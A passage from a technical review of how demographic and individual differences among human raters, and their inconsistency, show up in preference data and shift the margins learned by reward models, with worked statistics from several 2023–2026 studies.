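With five ideological groups and about 3,000 judgements, a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person would produce a V of about 0.11 by chance. The correlation may well be higher. *Who and What?* repeated the analysis of POPQUORN, a set of offensiveness ratings, and found that giving each annotator a personal baseline made the standard errors for traits about 3.6 times as large. With roughly 50 ratings per annotator, this implies a correlation of about 0.24, which would raise the chance V for the election labels to 0.17. Most of the reported associations are therefore no stronger than 34 people with different labelling habits could produce by chance.

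*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccination, used more people and a more balanced design. Its 201 American raters were split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. One rater from each group judged each of 2,000 comments, and each rater saw about 30. Raters marked whether the comment described the writer's own experience, someone else's or neither, whether the person was vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret about the vaccine.

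Party had a significant effect only on the first task (χ² = 22.85, p < 0.001), which looks like the least political of the three. With 6,000 labels, this χ² corresponds to a Cramér's V of only 0.044. The test also treats all the labels as independent. This overstates the significance by ignoring each rater's habits, but understates it by counting differences between comments as noise, even though all three parties judged the same comments. Correcting for both, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within raters, would reduce χ² to about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance.

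On the same task, all three pairs of parties agreed about equally well. Agreement beyond chance, measured by κ, was 0.509 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.514 for Democrats and independents, and 0.505 for Republicans and independents. The design doesn't allow a comparison with agreement within parties, because each comment had only one rater from each party. Overall agreement, also 0.509, is therefore practically the average of the three cross-party figures, and would be the same even if raters within each party agreed perfectly.

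The next table puts these gaps on the log-odds scale. It converts V to the gap between two equally large groups that together use a label half the time. The true gap would be larger for rare labels such as "Hate Speech". The last column shows whether the result would remain significant if each person's judgements were correlated with one another.

| Comparison | Source | As reported or derived | Log-odds, roughly | Still significant? |
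|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and model rankings | Petrova and colleagues | 2.8 places | 0.08–0.16, with the spacing assumed above | No test reported |
| Age and overall tie rate | Petrova and colleagues | 12.5% against 9.7% | 0.28 | Yes |
| Ideology and "Speculation" | Wang and colleagues | V = 0.27 | 1.1 | Yes at a correlation of 0.1, barely at 0.24 |
| Party affiliation and "Speculation" | Wang and colleagues | V = 0.17 | 0.7 | Yes at 0.1, no at 0.24 |
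| Residence and all labels | Wang and colleagues | V ≈ 0.08–0.15 | 0.3–0.6 | No |
| Party and whose experience | Stanley and colleagues | V = 0.044 | 0.2 | No at 0.1 |
| Party and vaccine regret | Stanley and colleagues | V = 0.023 | 0.1 | Not significant before correction |

The largest values come from the study with the fewest people, as one would expect when chance inflates the estimates. Only the first row resembles a difference in reward margins, because it concerns which answers people prefer. The other rows describe how often groups use a label or declare a tie. Few studies also train models on each group's ratings, as Ali and colleagues do with American and German raters.

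### Gaps that cancel across items

Stanley and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on how often raters saw vaccine regret in comments, but agreement about which comments expressed it varied between pairs of parties. It was 0.50 between Democrats and independents, 0.42 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.37 between Republicans and independents. With 67 raters per party, chance may explain part of that range. But disagreements between Republicans and independents may also have cancelled out, with each group seeing regret in about as many comments where the other did not.

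Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos built a measure called apunim to deal with this problem. In their simulation of men and women with opposite views of two comments, pooling gives each gender's ratings two peaks, just like everyone's ratings together, so dividing the raters by gender no longer seems to explain anything. Apunim avoids this by measuring division comment by comment and averaging only afterwards. The calculation has four steps:

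1. Measure how divided the ratings of one comment are. Find the most common rating, move away from it in both directions, and take the largest rise from one rating to the next. Dividing this rise by the height of the main peak gives a score called nDFU, which is 0 for a single peak and 1 for two equal, separate peaks. If 40% of raters choose 1 on a five-point scale, 10% each choose 2, 3 and 4, and 30% choose 5, the largest rise is 20 points and nDFU is 0.5.
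2. Compute nDFU using only one group's ratings, such as women's, and average it over all comments that divided the raters. Call the result P_group.
3. Divide the raters of each comment at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and compute nDFU again. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos do this 100 times. Averaging over the random splits and the comments gives P_random.
4. Compare the two averages:

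apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

A value of zero means the group is as divided as a random set of raters of the same size. According to the formula, a positive value means the group is more divided than that, and a negative value means it is more united. The paper interprets the signs the opposite way, with positive values indicating disagreement with other groups and negative values indicating division within the group. The formula and the explanation can't both be right, so the size of a value is easier to interpret than its sign.

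The values for men and women in DICES-990 are small. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the ratings on unfair bias and found 0.028 for men and −0.025 for women, both statistically significant. If random groups had an average nDFU of 0.20, men's would be 0.222 and women's 0.180. In DICES-350 the signs are reversed (−0.019 for men and 0.022 for women), and neither value is significant.

The significance test may make the DICES-990 result look more certain than it is. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe a one-sample t-test that compares the group's value with the mean value from the random splits. In such a test, drawing more random splits lowers the p-value even without new ratings. They tried a permutation test, which would compare the group's value with the whole range of random values, but dropped it because it took too much computing time.

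Values for other traits are larger but no more consistent. In DICES-990, apunim is −0.133 for Latino raters, −0.120 for White raters and 0.091 for Black raters, but in DICES-350 it is −0.043 for Black raters. The largest significant value, 0.53, is for transgender raters in a dataset of social media comments, but it comes from only 31 observations. In the same dataset, apunim rises steadily with religiousness, from −0.107 among raters who consider religion unimportant to 0.060 among those who consider it very important, although only the first of these values is significant.

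Apunim measures how united a group is, so it can't replace an effect size for the gap between groups. If all women rate a comment 1 and all men rate it 3, apunim is the same as if all men had rated it 5. Someone who wants to know how large the gap is still has to compare the groups' ratings on each comment.

### Which texts and which raters

*Who and What?* looks for the kinds of text that groups rate differently. It analyses four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic language, combining annotators' traits with linguistic features of each text, such as the number of slurs. Its statistical model pulls weak and uncertain effects strongly towards zero, and the analysis then keeps only effects whose 90% interval excludes zero.

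In two of the datasets, POPQUORN and a hate speech corpus, no annotator trait had an effect of its own that met this standard, but some combinations did. In POPQUORN, older annotators' ratings depended more on hateful words than younger annotators' did, so the age gap changed with the wording of the comment. In the hate speech corpus, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. Comparing all older annotators with all younger ones would average these opposite gaps together.

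The third dataset, D3CODE, has the most ratings per text, about 32, and its 4,309 annotators come from several countries. Roughly 40% of the effects that met the standard in this dataset were interactions between particular kinds of words and annotators' traits. For example, women seemed to respond more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution. The researchers suggest having many women of different backgrounds rate texts with slurs aimed at women, because such differences disappear when a dataset keeps only the majority label.

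In the fourth dataset, a collection of social media comments, people's attitudes to each comment predicted their ratings more consistently than demographic traits did. Whether annotators were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought the site should remove it both had effects in all three samples the researchers analysed. This is not very surprising, because someone who wants a comment removed has already judged it to be bad.

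A few of these interactions may be accidents of sampling. When the researchers randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both. To the researchers, this suggests that individual reactions to particular texts account for much of the variation. They also found that one interaction in the hate speech corpus, between Hindu annotators and texts full of slang or misspellings, arose because more Hindu annotators had happened to receive such texts.

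The statistical model gives each annotator a personal baseline, but not a personal sensitivity to hateful words or slurs. The researchers found it computationally infeasible to include both. If individuals vary in that sensitivity, the model will overstate the certainty of differences in it between age groups or genders, much as models without personal baselines overstate the certainty of overall differences between groups.

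In the POPQUORN reanalysis, adding a personal baseline for each annotator hardly changed the estimated differences between groups. On the five-point scale, annotators aged 60 to 64 rated comments about 0.50 points higher than those aged 25 to 29 before the baselines were added, and 0.49 points higher afterwards. Women rated comments 0.02 points lower than men before and 0.01 points lower afterwards. The 262 annotators were too few to show whether the half-point age gap was more than chance.

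## How groups compare with individuals and with inconsistent answers

The half-point age gap in POPQUORN was hard to tell from chance because annotators of the same age often differ by more than half a point. One annotator's ratings can also change from day to day. Knowing how much individuals vary helps in judging how much a gap between groups matters.

### The parts of a rating

When many people score many answers, statisticians can write each score as a sum:

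score = average + answer + group + person + (answer × group) + (answer × person) + moment

The answer term is how much raters in general like the answer. The group and person terms are level differences. The group term is how generously the group scores, and the person term is how generously this person scores compared with the rest of the group. The terms in brackets are order differences, which measure how much more the group or the person likes this particular answer than their general generosity would predict. The moment term is whatever would change if the same person scored the same answer again. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, so each term accounts for a share of it.

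Few datasets can fully separate differences between groups, differences between individuals, and inconsistency in one person's ratings. Distinguishing a person's lasting taste for an answer from a passing mood requires that person to rate the same answer more than once.

Sadab and Sakhawat separated some of these terms in their emoji benchmark, where three people rated eight language models. Excluding differences between the models, 29.1% of the variance came from how generous each rater was overall, and 22.9% from how generous each was towards particular sentences. Both raise or lower all eight models' scores for a sentence together, so more than half of this variance didn't affect which model a rater preferred. The residual, another 32.6%, mixes finer differences in taste with momentary ones. Because the three raters were similar in age and education, the benchmark can't show how much of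 the variance would lie between groups.

Larger datasets suggest that recorded traits usually explain little. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examines ten datasets of subjective judgements and finds that annotators' traits explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance, even though some datasets include attitudes and habits as well as demographics. In a US political survey, such variables explain more than 70%, probably because a person's other political views nearly determine the answer.

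A detailed profile can explain more. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of people's emotional responses to news, the news content explains 13.1% of the variance in how stirred people felt. Adding many personal variables raises this to 28.6%, and using each person's identity instead raises it to 31.7%. But a long profile comes close to identifying the person, so these figures don't show how much a single trait such as age would explain.

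Treating a group average as a fact about each member is the ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950. In the earlier example, group A chooses the warmer answer 52% of the time and group B 48%, while individual rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If we pick one person at random from each group, the member of group A has the higher rate only 57% of the time. Group membership accounts for 1.6% of the variance in individual rates.

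*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tests whether demographic traits help predict individual annotators' judgements of toxic comments. Adding layers shared by annotators with the same traits to a model that already had a separate layer for each annotator did not significantly improve its predictions. An annotator's own layer can already capture whatever that person has in common with a group. The result therefore suggests that traits add little once a model has a layer for each annotator, but there could still be a real gap between group averages. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that traits such as gender and politics affect socially charged judgements but do not consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging word similarity.

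A group gap can affect training even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variance. Personal differences largely average out over many raters, but the group gap remains however many raters a developer hires from one group. If a developer replaces an even mix with 1,000 people from group A, the expected rate of warmer choices rises by 2 points. Chance differences in which 1,000 people are hired typically shift the actual rate by only 0.5 points. With 100 raters, chance typically shifts it by 1.6 points, almost as much as switching from an even mix to group A.

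### Each rater's own scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each PRISM participant uses the rating slider. The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's pooled preferences, so that each answer has a reward r.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts rewards into that rater's scores: score = slope × r + offset + noise.
3. Pull each rater's slope and offset towards the values for the whole population.

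The last step applies the shrinkage formula of the hierarchical models described earlier to individuals instead of groups. The weight on a rater's own fit is ω = τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is now the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that fit, which falls as the person gives more ratings. In PRISM, offsets have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points on the 100-point scale, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 23.5. Suppose a rater's own fit gives an offset 20 points above average. With six ratings, the minimum Raj accepts, ω is about 0.56 and the estimate is 11 points above average. With 45 ratings, about the PRISM average, ω is 0.90 and the estimate is 18 points above average.

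Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 raters. A single line for all raters gave a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line. The separate lines with shrinkage removed about a sixth of the variance that the single line left unexplained. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of scattered ratings, the gain fell to 5.88%, so part of the original gain came from features of particular conversations, such as their topics, rather than from raters' lasting habits.

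Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which are differences in the overall level of people's scores. Shrinking only the offsets gives a 7.46% gain, and shrinking only the slopes gives 0.74%. The model ranks 68.34% of pairs correctly with or without the personal lines, because an upward-sloping line never changes the order of one person's scores. Offsets also cancel when a developer trains on choices between answers that the same person judged.

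Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English could explain the raters' slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the association between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. For two groups of equal size, this is a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale. A random member of the more generous gender would have a higher offset than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time.

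The other traits may still have small effects that could easily have gone undetected. If Raj corrected for all 12 tests, a trait that divides raters into two equal groups would need to explain about 1.2% of the variance, a gap of 2.4 points, to have a 90% chance of being detected. The gender gap may also partly reflect differences in topic, since PRISM participants chose their own topics and women and men chose somewhat different ones. Raj's conclusion that demographic groups can't replace individual calibration seems well supported, because even a 3-point gap is small compared with personal differences of nearly 11 points.

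### Personal preferences beyond the shared ones

Raj's results say little about order differences, which are the ones that matter for choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, look for them by giving each person a reward function with a shared part and a personal part:

reward for person u = e · V(w + δ_u)

An existing reward model turns each answer into a list e of 4,096 numbers. The columns of V are up to 20 directions in the space of these lists, which might correspond to qualities like confidence or fluency. The weights w measure how much people in general value each direction, and δ_u measures how person u differs from that. The researchers fitted V, w and every δ_u with the Bradley–Terry model. They then set every δ_u to zero and checked how much worse the fitted model predicted choices that were not used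 to fit it.

On Community Alignment, the model was about as accurate without its personal parts as with them. The shared part raised accuracy by about 3 points over the existing reward model's 64%, while removing the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points. The result held when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps personal parts small, and when they kept only people with at least 250 pairs. Fitting a personal part for 60 new people from a few of their choices did not help either, and with five pairs each it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

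Some earlier evidence for personal reward functions also turned out to be weak. The released code for LoRe, an older method, formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its brackets and quotation marks. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, LoRe's accuracy at predicting choices fell from about 98% to 59%.

A null result could also mean that the method can't find personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in PRISM. They divided participants into two groups, made one favour a certain direction and the other oppose it, and used 15 pairs per person. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it. Personal directions predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction.

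The experiment makes it unlikely that PRISM participants divide into opposed camps as sharply as the planted groups did, at least along directions the existing reward model can represent. It doesn't show how weak a preference must be for the method to miss it, because the smallest signal the researchers planted was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. With 15 choices, one person's rate of choosing warmer answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a personal lean of a few points is nearly impossible to detect. The Community Alignment sample has more data per person, with a median of 225 pairs, but only 200 people. The ± 0.0019 covers only the spread across repeated fits, not the uncertainty from sampling so few people.

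Accuracy is also a poor measure of mild disagreement. In the earlier example, 63% of one group and 57% of another chose the secular condolence. The secular answer is the best guess for both groups, so giving a model the rater's group doesn't change its accuracy. The null result is therefore compatible with the small group differences this report covers. A group term would also be easier to estimate than a personal one, because it can draw on the choices of hundreds of people.

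In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of the same small Llama model on the original PRISM preferences. One used everyone's pooled choices, while the other also learned a short code for each participant. Two years later, 530 participants from 52 countries talked to both versions, the untuned model, and a model whose prompt described the participant, without knowing which was which.

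| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 points |
| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 points |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 points |

The personal code added 1.46 points out of 100 over pooled training, a small but significant gain, so about three quarters of the improvement over the untuned model came from training on pooled preferences. For first choices, the two tuned models differed by 0.113 in log-odds, which would mean a 53 to 47 split if people chose only between them. This difference was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.054), and the final rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.31).

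These results are fairly consistent if personal preferences exist but are weak compared with shared ones. A 53 to 47 split would make a reward model only slightly more accurate. Demographic descriptions seemed even less useful. Models given only a participant's demographic details, such as age, gender and employment status, received an average rating of 52. The average was 59 for models also given a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations, and 65 for models using the personal code. Some of the gap is due to length, because participants preferred longer answers and the models with descriptions wrote shorter ones.

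### Answers that change

Some of what looks like personal taste is inconsistency. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants rank the four models and also rate them on a slider in the same session. The favourite was the same on both measures in only 68.8% of trials. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. General views seem more stable. When PRISM-X participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences.

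In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference. One PRISM participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same participant had scored replies to nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer, so participants may have had good reason to give different scores in the other 71.

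In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made equivalent requests in different words, and in 16.7% of the comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of each person's ratings on a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from the more consistent half, the less consistent half or the whole group, and compared the majority labels.

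The appendix reports 17 flipped labels when the panels contained only consistent raters, and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones. These total 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to be the sum of the two comparisons. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters would flip about 11% of labels. Some labels would flip even if the raters were split in half at random, because a panel of five can easily produce either label on a borderline prompt.

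The filter may also remove reliable people. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests about self-harm will give widely spread ratings on that theme, and so look inconsistent. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half changes the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise. The data don't show which standard is better.

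In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters remember their own choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. Many justified the swapped answer, including one who praised the "specific and accurate information" in a text that called Lucifer a planet.

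Psychologists call this choice blindness. It shows that a written justification is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. It doesn't show that the original choice was random, because participants made that choice before the swap and Wu didn't ask them to choose again. Some justifications also fitted the original choice, even though the writer hadn't reported the swap. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because all the detections came from 11 people and Wu treated the 200 trials as independent.

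### When inconsistency looks like a difference in values

If all groups were equally inconsistent, inconsistent answers would make differences between them harder to detect. If one group is less consistent than another, the groups can seem to differ in values when they don't. Suppose 70% of each group prefer the warmer of two answers, but members of group A choose at random 10% of the time and members of group B 30% of the time. On average, group A will choose the warmer answer 68% of the time and group B 64%.

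| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True preference for the warmer answer | 70% | 70% |
| Random answers | 10% | 30% |
| Observed choices of the warmer answer | 68% | 64% |
| Observed log-odds | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Same choice when asked again | 90.5% | 74.5% |

The groups now differ by 4 points, as in the running example, although their values are identical. Group B's noise is realistic, since it would produce inconsistent answers about as often as Abercrombie and colleagues found.

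This false difference reverses on prompts where most raters prefer the less warm answer, because random answers pull each group's observed rate towards 50%. If only 30% of each group truly prefer the warmer answer, the observed rates would be 32% for group A and 36% for group B, so group B would now seem to like warmth more. A real difference in preference for warmth would usually keep the same direction on both kinds of prompt. A difference in noise alone also can't make most of one group choose a different answer from most of the other, except through sampling error.

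Asking some questions twice is a more direct test. In the example, the groups differ by 16 percentage points in how often they repeat their choice, but by only 4 in what they choose. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference in consistency, a study would need about 110 independent repeated questions per group. For the difference in preference, it would need about 2,900 independent choices per group.

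Researchers still know little about whether real groups differ in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency of 97 PluriHarms raters from their demographics, politics, habits and psychological traits. They found little or no effect and concluded that inconsistency isn't a feature of particular groups. The coefficients for race, age and politics were all close to zero. Women's inconsistency score was 0.044 higher than men's (standard error 0.024), a difference just short of statistical significance.

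That estimate of 0.044 is about half the standard deviation of the remaining differences between individuals (about 0.09), and its 95% interval extends to a full standard deviation. With 97 people, the study can't rule out a moderate difference between women and men. Its measure also counts careful distinctions as inconsistency, so researchers would need to check even a confirmed difference with repeated questions. The topic seems to matter more than the person, because differences between harm themes account for over four times as much of the variation as differences between raters.

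Random answers also affect the reward model. Wu trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average reward margin in a small model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling only 0.9 points when 10% of the pairs were swapped. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of hiring less consistent raters.

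Repeating questions can't reveal every false difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own meaning consistently. If each meaning were more common in a different group, the groups would consistently rank responses differently even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. Clearer instructions might remove this difference, but a reward model trained on the existing choices would learn it like any other preference.

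## How a group difference enters the reward model

A reward model learns one margin for each pair of answers, regardless of which raters compared them. When two groups of raters disagree, that margin depends on how often each group preferred each answer and on how many of the labels each group supplied.

### One margin for two groups

Let group A supply a share w of the labels on a pair of answers and prefer answer 1, say the warmer one, with probability p_A. Group B supplies the rest and prefers answer 1 with probability p_B. The share of all labels that favour answer 1 is then

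p = w × p_A + (1 − w) × p_B

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference in the same way, as the average of its members' probabilities. With enough labels, the fitted margin is again the log-odds of this share:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

If p_A is 0.55 and p_B is 0.45, the groups lean slightly in opposite directions, and the margin depends entirely on who supplied the labels:

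| Group A's share of the labels | Pooled preference for answer 1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.20 |

When the two groups have equal shares, their leanings cancel and the reward model scores the answers equally. An 80/20 split produces a tilt of 0.12. An answer that wins 70% of the time has a margin of 0.85, about seven times as large. The tilt's effect on the trained model also depends on how strongly the developer optimises against the reward model.

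For small changes there is a shortcut:

tilt ≈ change in share × gap ÷ (p(1 − p))

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.12. Dividing by p(1 − p) converts the gap from percentage points to log-odds, so the tilt is roughly the change in share times the gap in log-odds. In the HUMAINE rankings, for example, the model's starting assumption was that two age groups typically differ by 0.19 in log-odds, so moving from equal shares to 80/20 would produce a tilt of about 0.06. Pooling can't produce a tilt larger than the gap between the groups, because the pooled preference always lies between theirs.

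The same gap in percentage points shifts the margin more when both groups strongly prefer the same answer. If 95% of group A and 85% of group B choose answer 1, moving from an even mix of raters to 80% group A raises the margin by 0.39, from 2.20 to 2.59. The shortcut is less accurate here and gives an increase of 0.33. Answer 1 still scores higher with either mix.

*PAFO* (2026) calls a reward model trained on mixed data "majority-oriented" because it tends to learn the majority group's preferences. In the 80/20 example, the model's margin has the same direction as group A's but is smaller, at 0.12 compared with 0.20.

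Pooling has a similar effect when raters follow different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer on 52.4% of these prompts, and the one trained on the harmlessness labels on 3.7%. A model trained on both preferred it on 25.1%, close to the midpoint of 28%. This is only a loose check of the formula, because the two halves of the dataset also contain different prompts.

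### More than two answers

The formula is exact for one pair, but a reward model has to fit comparisons among many answers using a single score for each answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of groups that each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

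The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers the developer collected. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups strongly disagree about two answers. Raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses which of the first two a DPO-trained model prefers. They found a similar sensitivity in 5,101 Americans' replies to a Pew survey question about buying an electric vehicle. Borda count and the average reward across political groups ranked different options first, and a moderate change in the sampled alternatives changed the Borda winner.

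This problem is much less serious for small differences. In the two-group example, the groups' margins between the first two answers are 5 and −6, which average −0.5. Their pooled choices imply a margin of only −0.01, because choice probabilities near 0% or 100% barely change as a preference gets stronger. If one group instead prefers an answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, with an 80/20 split between the groups, the average margin and the pooled margin are both 0.12.

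### Random errors and consistent leanings

With 100 labels on a pair, chance typically moves the observed share by 5 percentage points, more than the 3-point gap between 50% and 53%. With 10,000 labels, the typical error is half a point. More labels from the same mix of raters therefore help the reward model learn a consistent group difference instead of diluting it.

Random mistakes by raters have a different effect. If raters record the wrong choice at a rate η, the expected share becomes p + (1 − 2p)η, a result that *ROPO* (2024) derives for DPO. Like the random answers of inconsistent raters, mistakes pull the share towards 50%:

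| True preference | Margin without mistakes | Share with 10% of labels flipped | Margin with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 66% | 0.66 |

Both margins shrink by about a fifth, and collecting more labels with the same error rate doesn't restore them. But the mistakes don't reverse either preference, and the tilt is still about a seventh of the larger margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that noise with the same distribution for every answer doesn't change the ranking by average utility.

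Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The reward models still followed the same kind of scaling curve as with clean labels, though less closely, and the researchers suspect it takes more comparisons to average out the noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised labels in HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which raters score answers from 1 to 5. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all.

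A systematic shift in the labels barely affected the benchmark results in that second study. But a tilt as small as 0.12 would rarely affect accuracy, so this result doesn't show that consistent differences between raters are harmless.

Methods for correcting labeling mistakes can also remove real differences between groups. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) models a crowdworker's choices as a mixture of the common reward r and its opposite, −r, with equal weights for someone who labels at random. In this model, a rater whose group prefers the opposite answers looks incompetent. The loss function in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives no weight to a pair if the estimated chance of a flipped label is 50%. If two groups split evenly over a pair, the method could treat their disagreement as error and ignore the pair.

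### A temporary group of raters

Some consistent leanings may come from working conditions instead of lasting traits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress may favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the supportive answer by δ, the pooled preference is

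p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the preference without stress. This is the two-group formula again, with f as the stressed raters' share and δ as the gap. If p₀ is 0.5, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, the pooled preference is 0.53 and the margin is again 0.12.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also have ratings that shift together. Through the design effect, this makes the average shift of f × δ harder to measure, but it doesn't change its size.

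Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework offers a formula, but they describe their values as illustrative and say that the size of the effect in real systems "remains to be measured". Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference ranking. A δ of 15 points would be about three times the typical age gap assumed in the HUMAINE model.

A company with timestamps and rater IDs could test whether stress affects raters' choices by checking whether those choices drift during a session or after distressing prompts. Stable choices, after allowing for the topic, the model version and changes to the rating guidelines, would weaken the hypothesis. If the effect is real, balancing raters by age or politics wouldn't necessarily remove it, because the same person may choose differently under stress.

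### Level differences in choices and in scores

A level difference between rater groups cancels when each rater compares answers to the same prompt, because it adds the same constant to both scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the constant can even differ between prompts, because comparing answers to one prompt never shows whether they are better overall than the answers to another.

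Some developers instead train a reward model to predict raters' scores directly, for example with the scores in HelpSteer2. By minimising the squared error, the model learns the average score for each kind of answer. A level difference between groups can then add an extra term to the difference between two answers:

extra difference = level difference × (A's share of scores for answer 1 − A's share for answer 2)

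The term is zero if the groups score both answers in the same proportions. But if group A scores everything 10 points higher and supplies 80% of the scores for warm answers and 20% for cool ones, warm answers gain 6 points over cool ones because more of their scores came from the higher-scoring group. Raj's PRISM analysis implies a gap of about 3 points between women's and men's offsets, for which the same imbalance would add about 1.8 points.

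A group that spreads its scores more widely has more influence on the average, even if the groups are the same size. If group A scores two answers 80 and 60 while group B scores them 55 and 60, the averages are 67.5 and 60, so the first answer wins. If the raters had instead picked the better answer, the groups would have tied.

Whether that extra influence is desirable depends on why the group spreads its scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Their choices teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though this information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Scores could express how much it matters to them, but a wide spread may only reflect how someone uses a slider.

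Choices also seem to produce more consistent rankings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. They present this as evidence that choices reduce the effect of experts using the scale differently. But an expert scoring every painting higher by the same amount can't explain the gap, because that wouldn't change the expert's ranking. A five-point scale forces many ties among 50 paintings, and a generous expert who rarely gives low scores will produce even more.

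### When groups write different prompts

In the formula, w is a group's share of the labels on a particular kind of prompt. It can differ from the group's share of the whole dataset when raters write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM. Suppose two groups each supply half of all labels, but group A writes 90% of the health prompts and group B writes 90% of the work prompts. With the same 55% and 45% preferences for warmer answers, the pooled preference is 54% on health prompts and 46% on work prompts. The reward model then favours warmer answers by a margin of 0.16 on health prompts and disfavours them by the same margin on work prompts, although the whole dataset is balanced.

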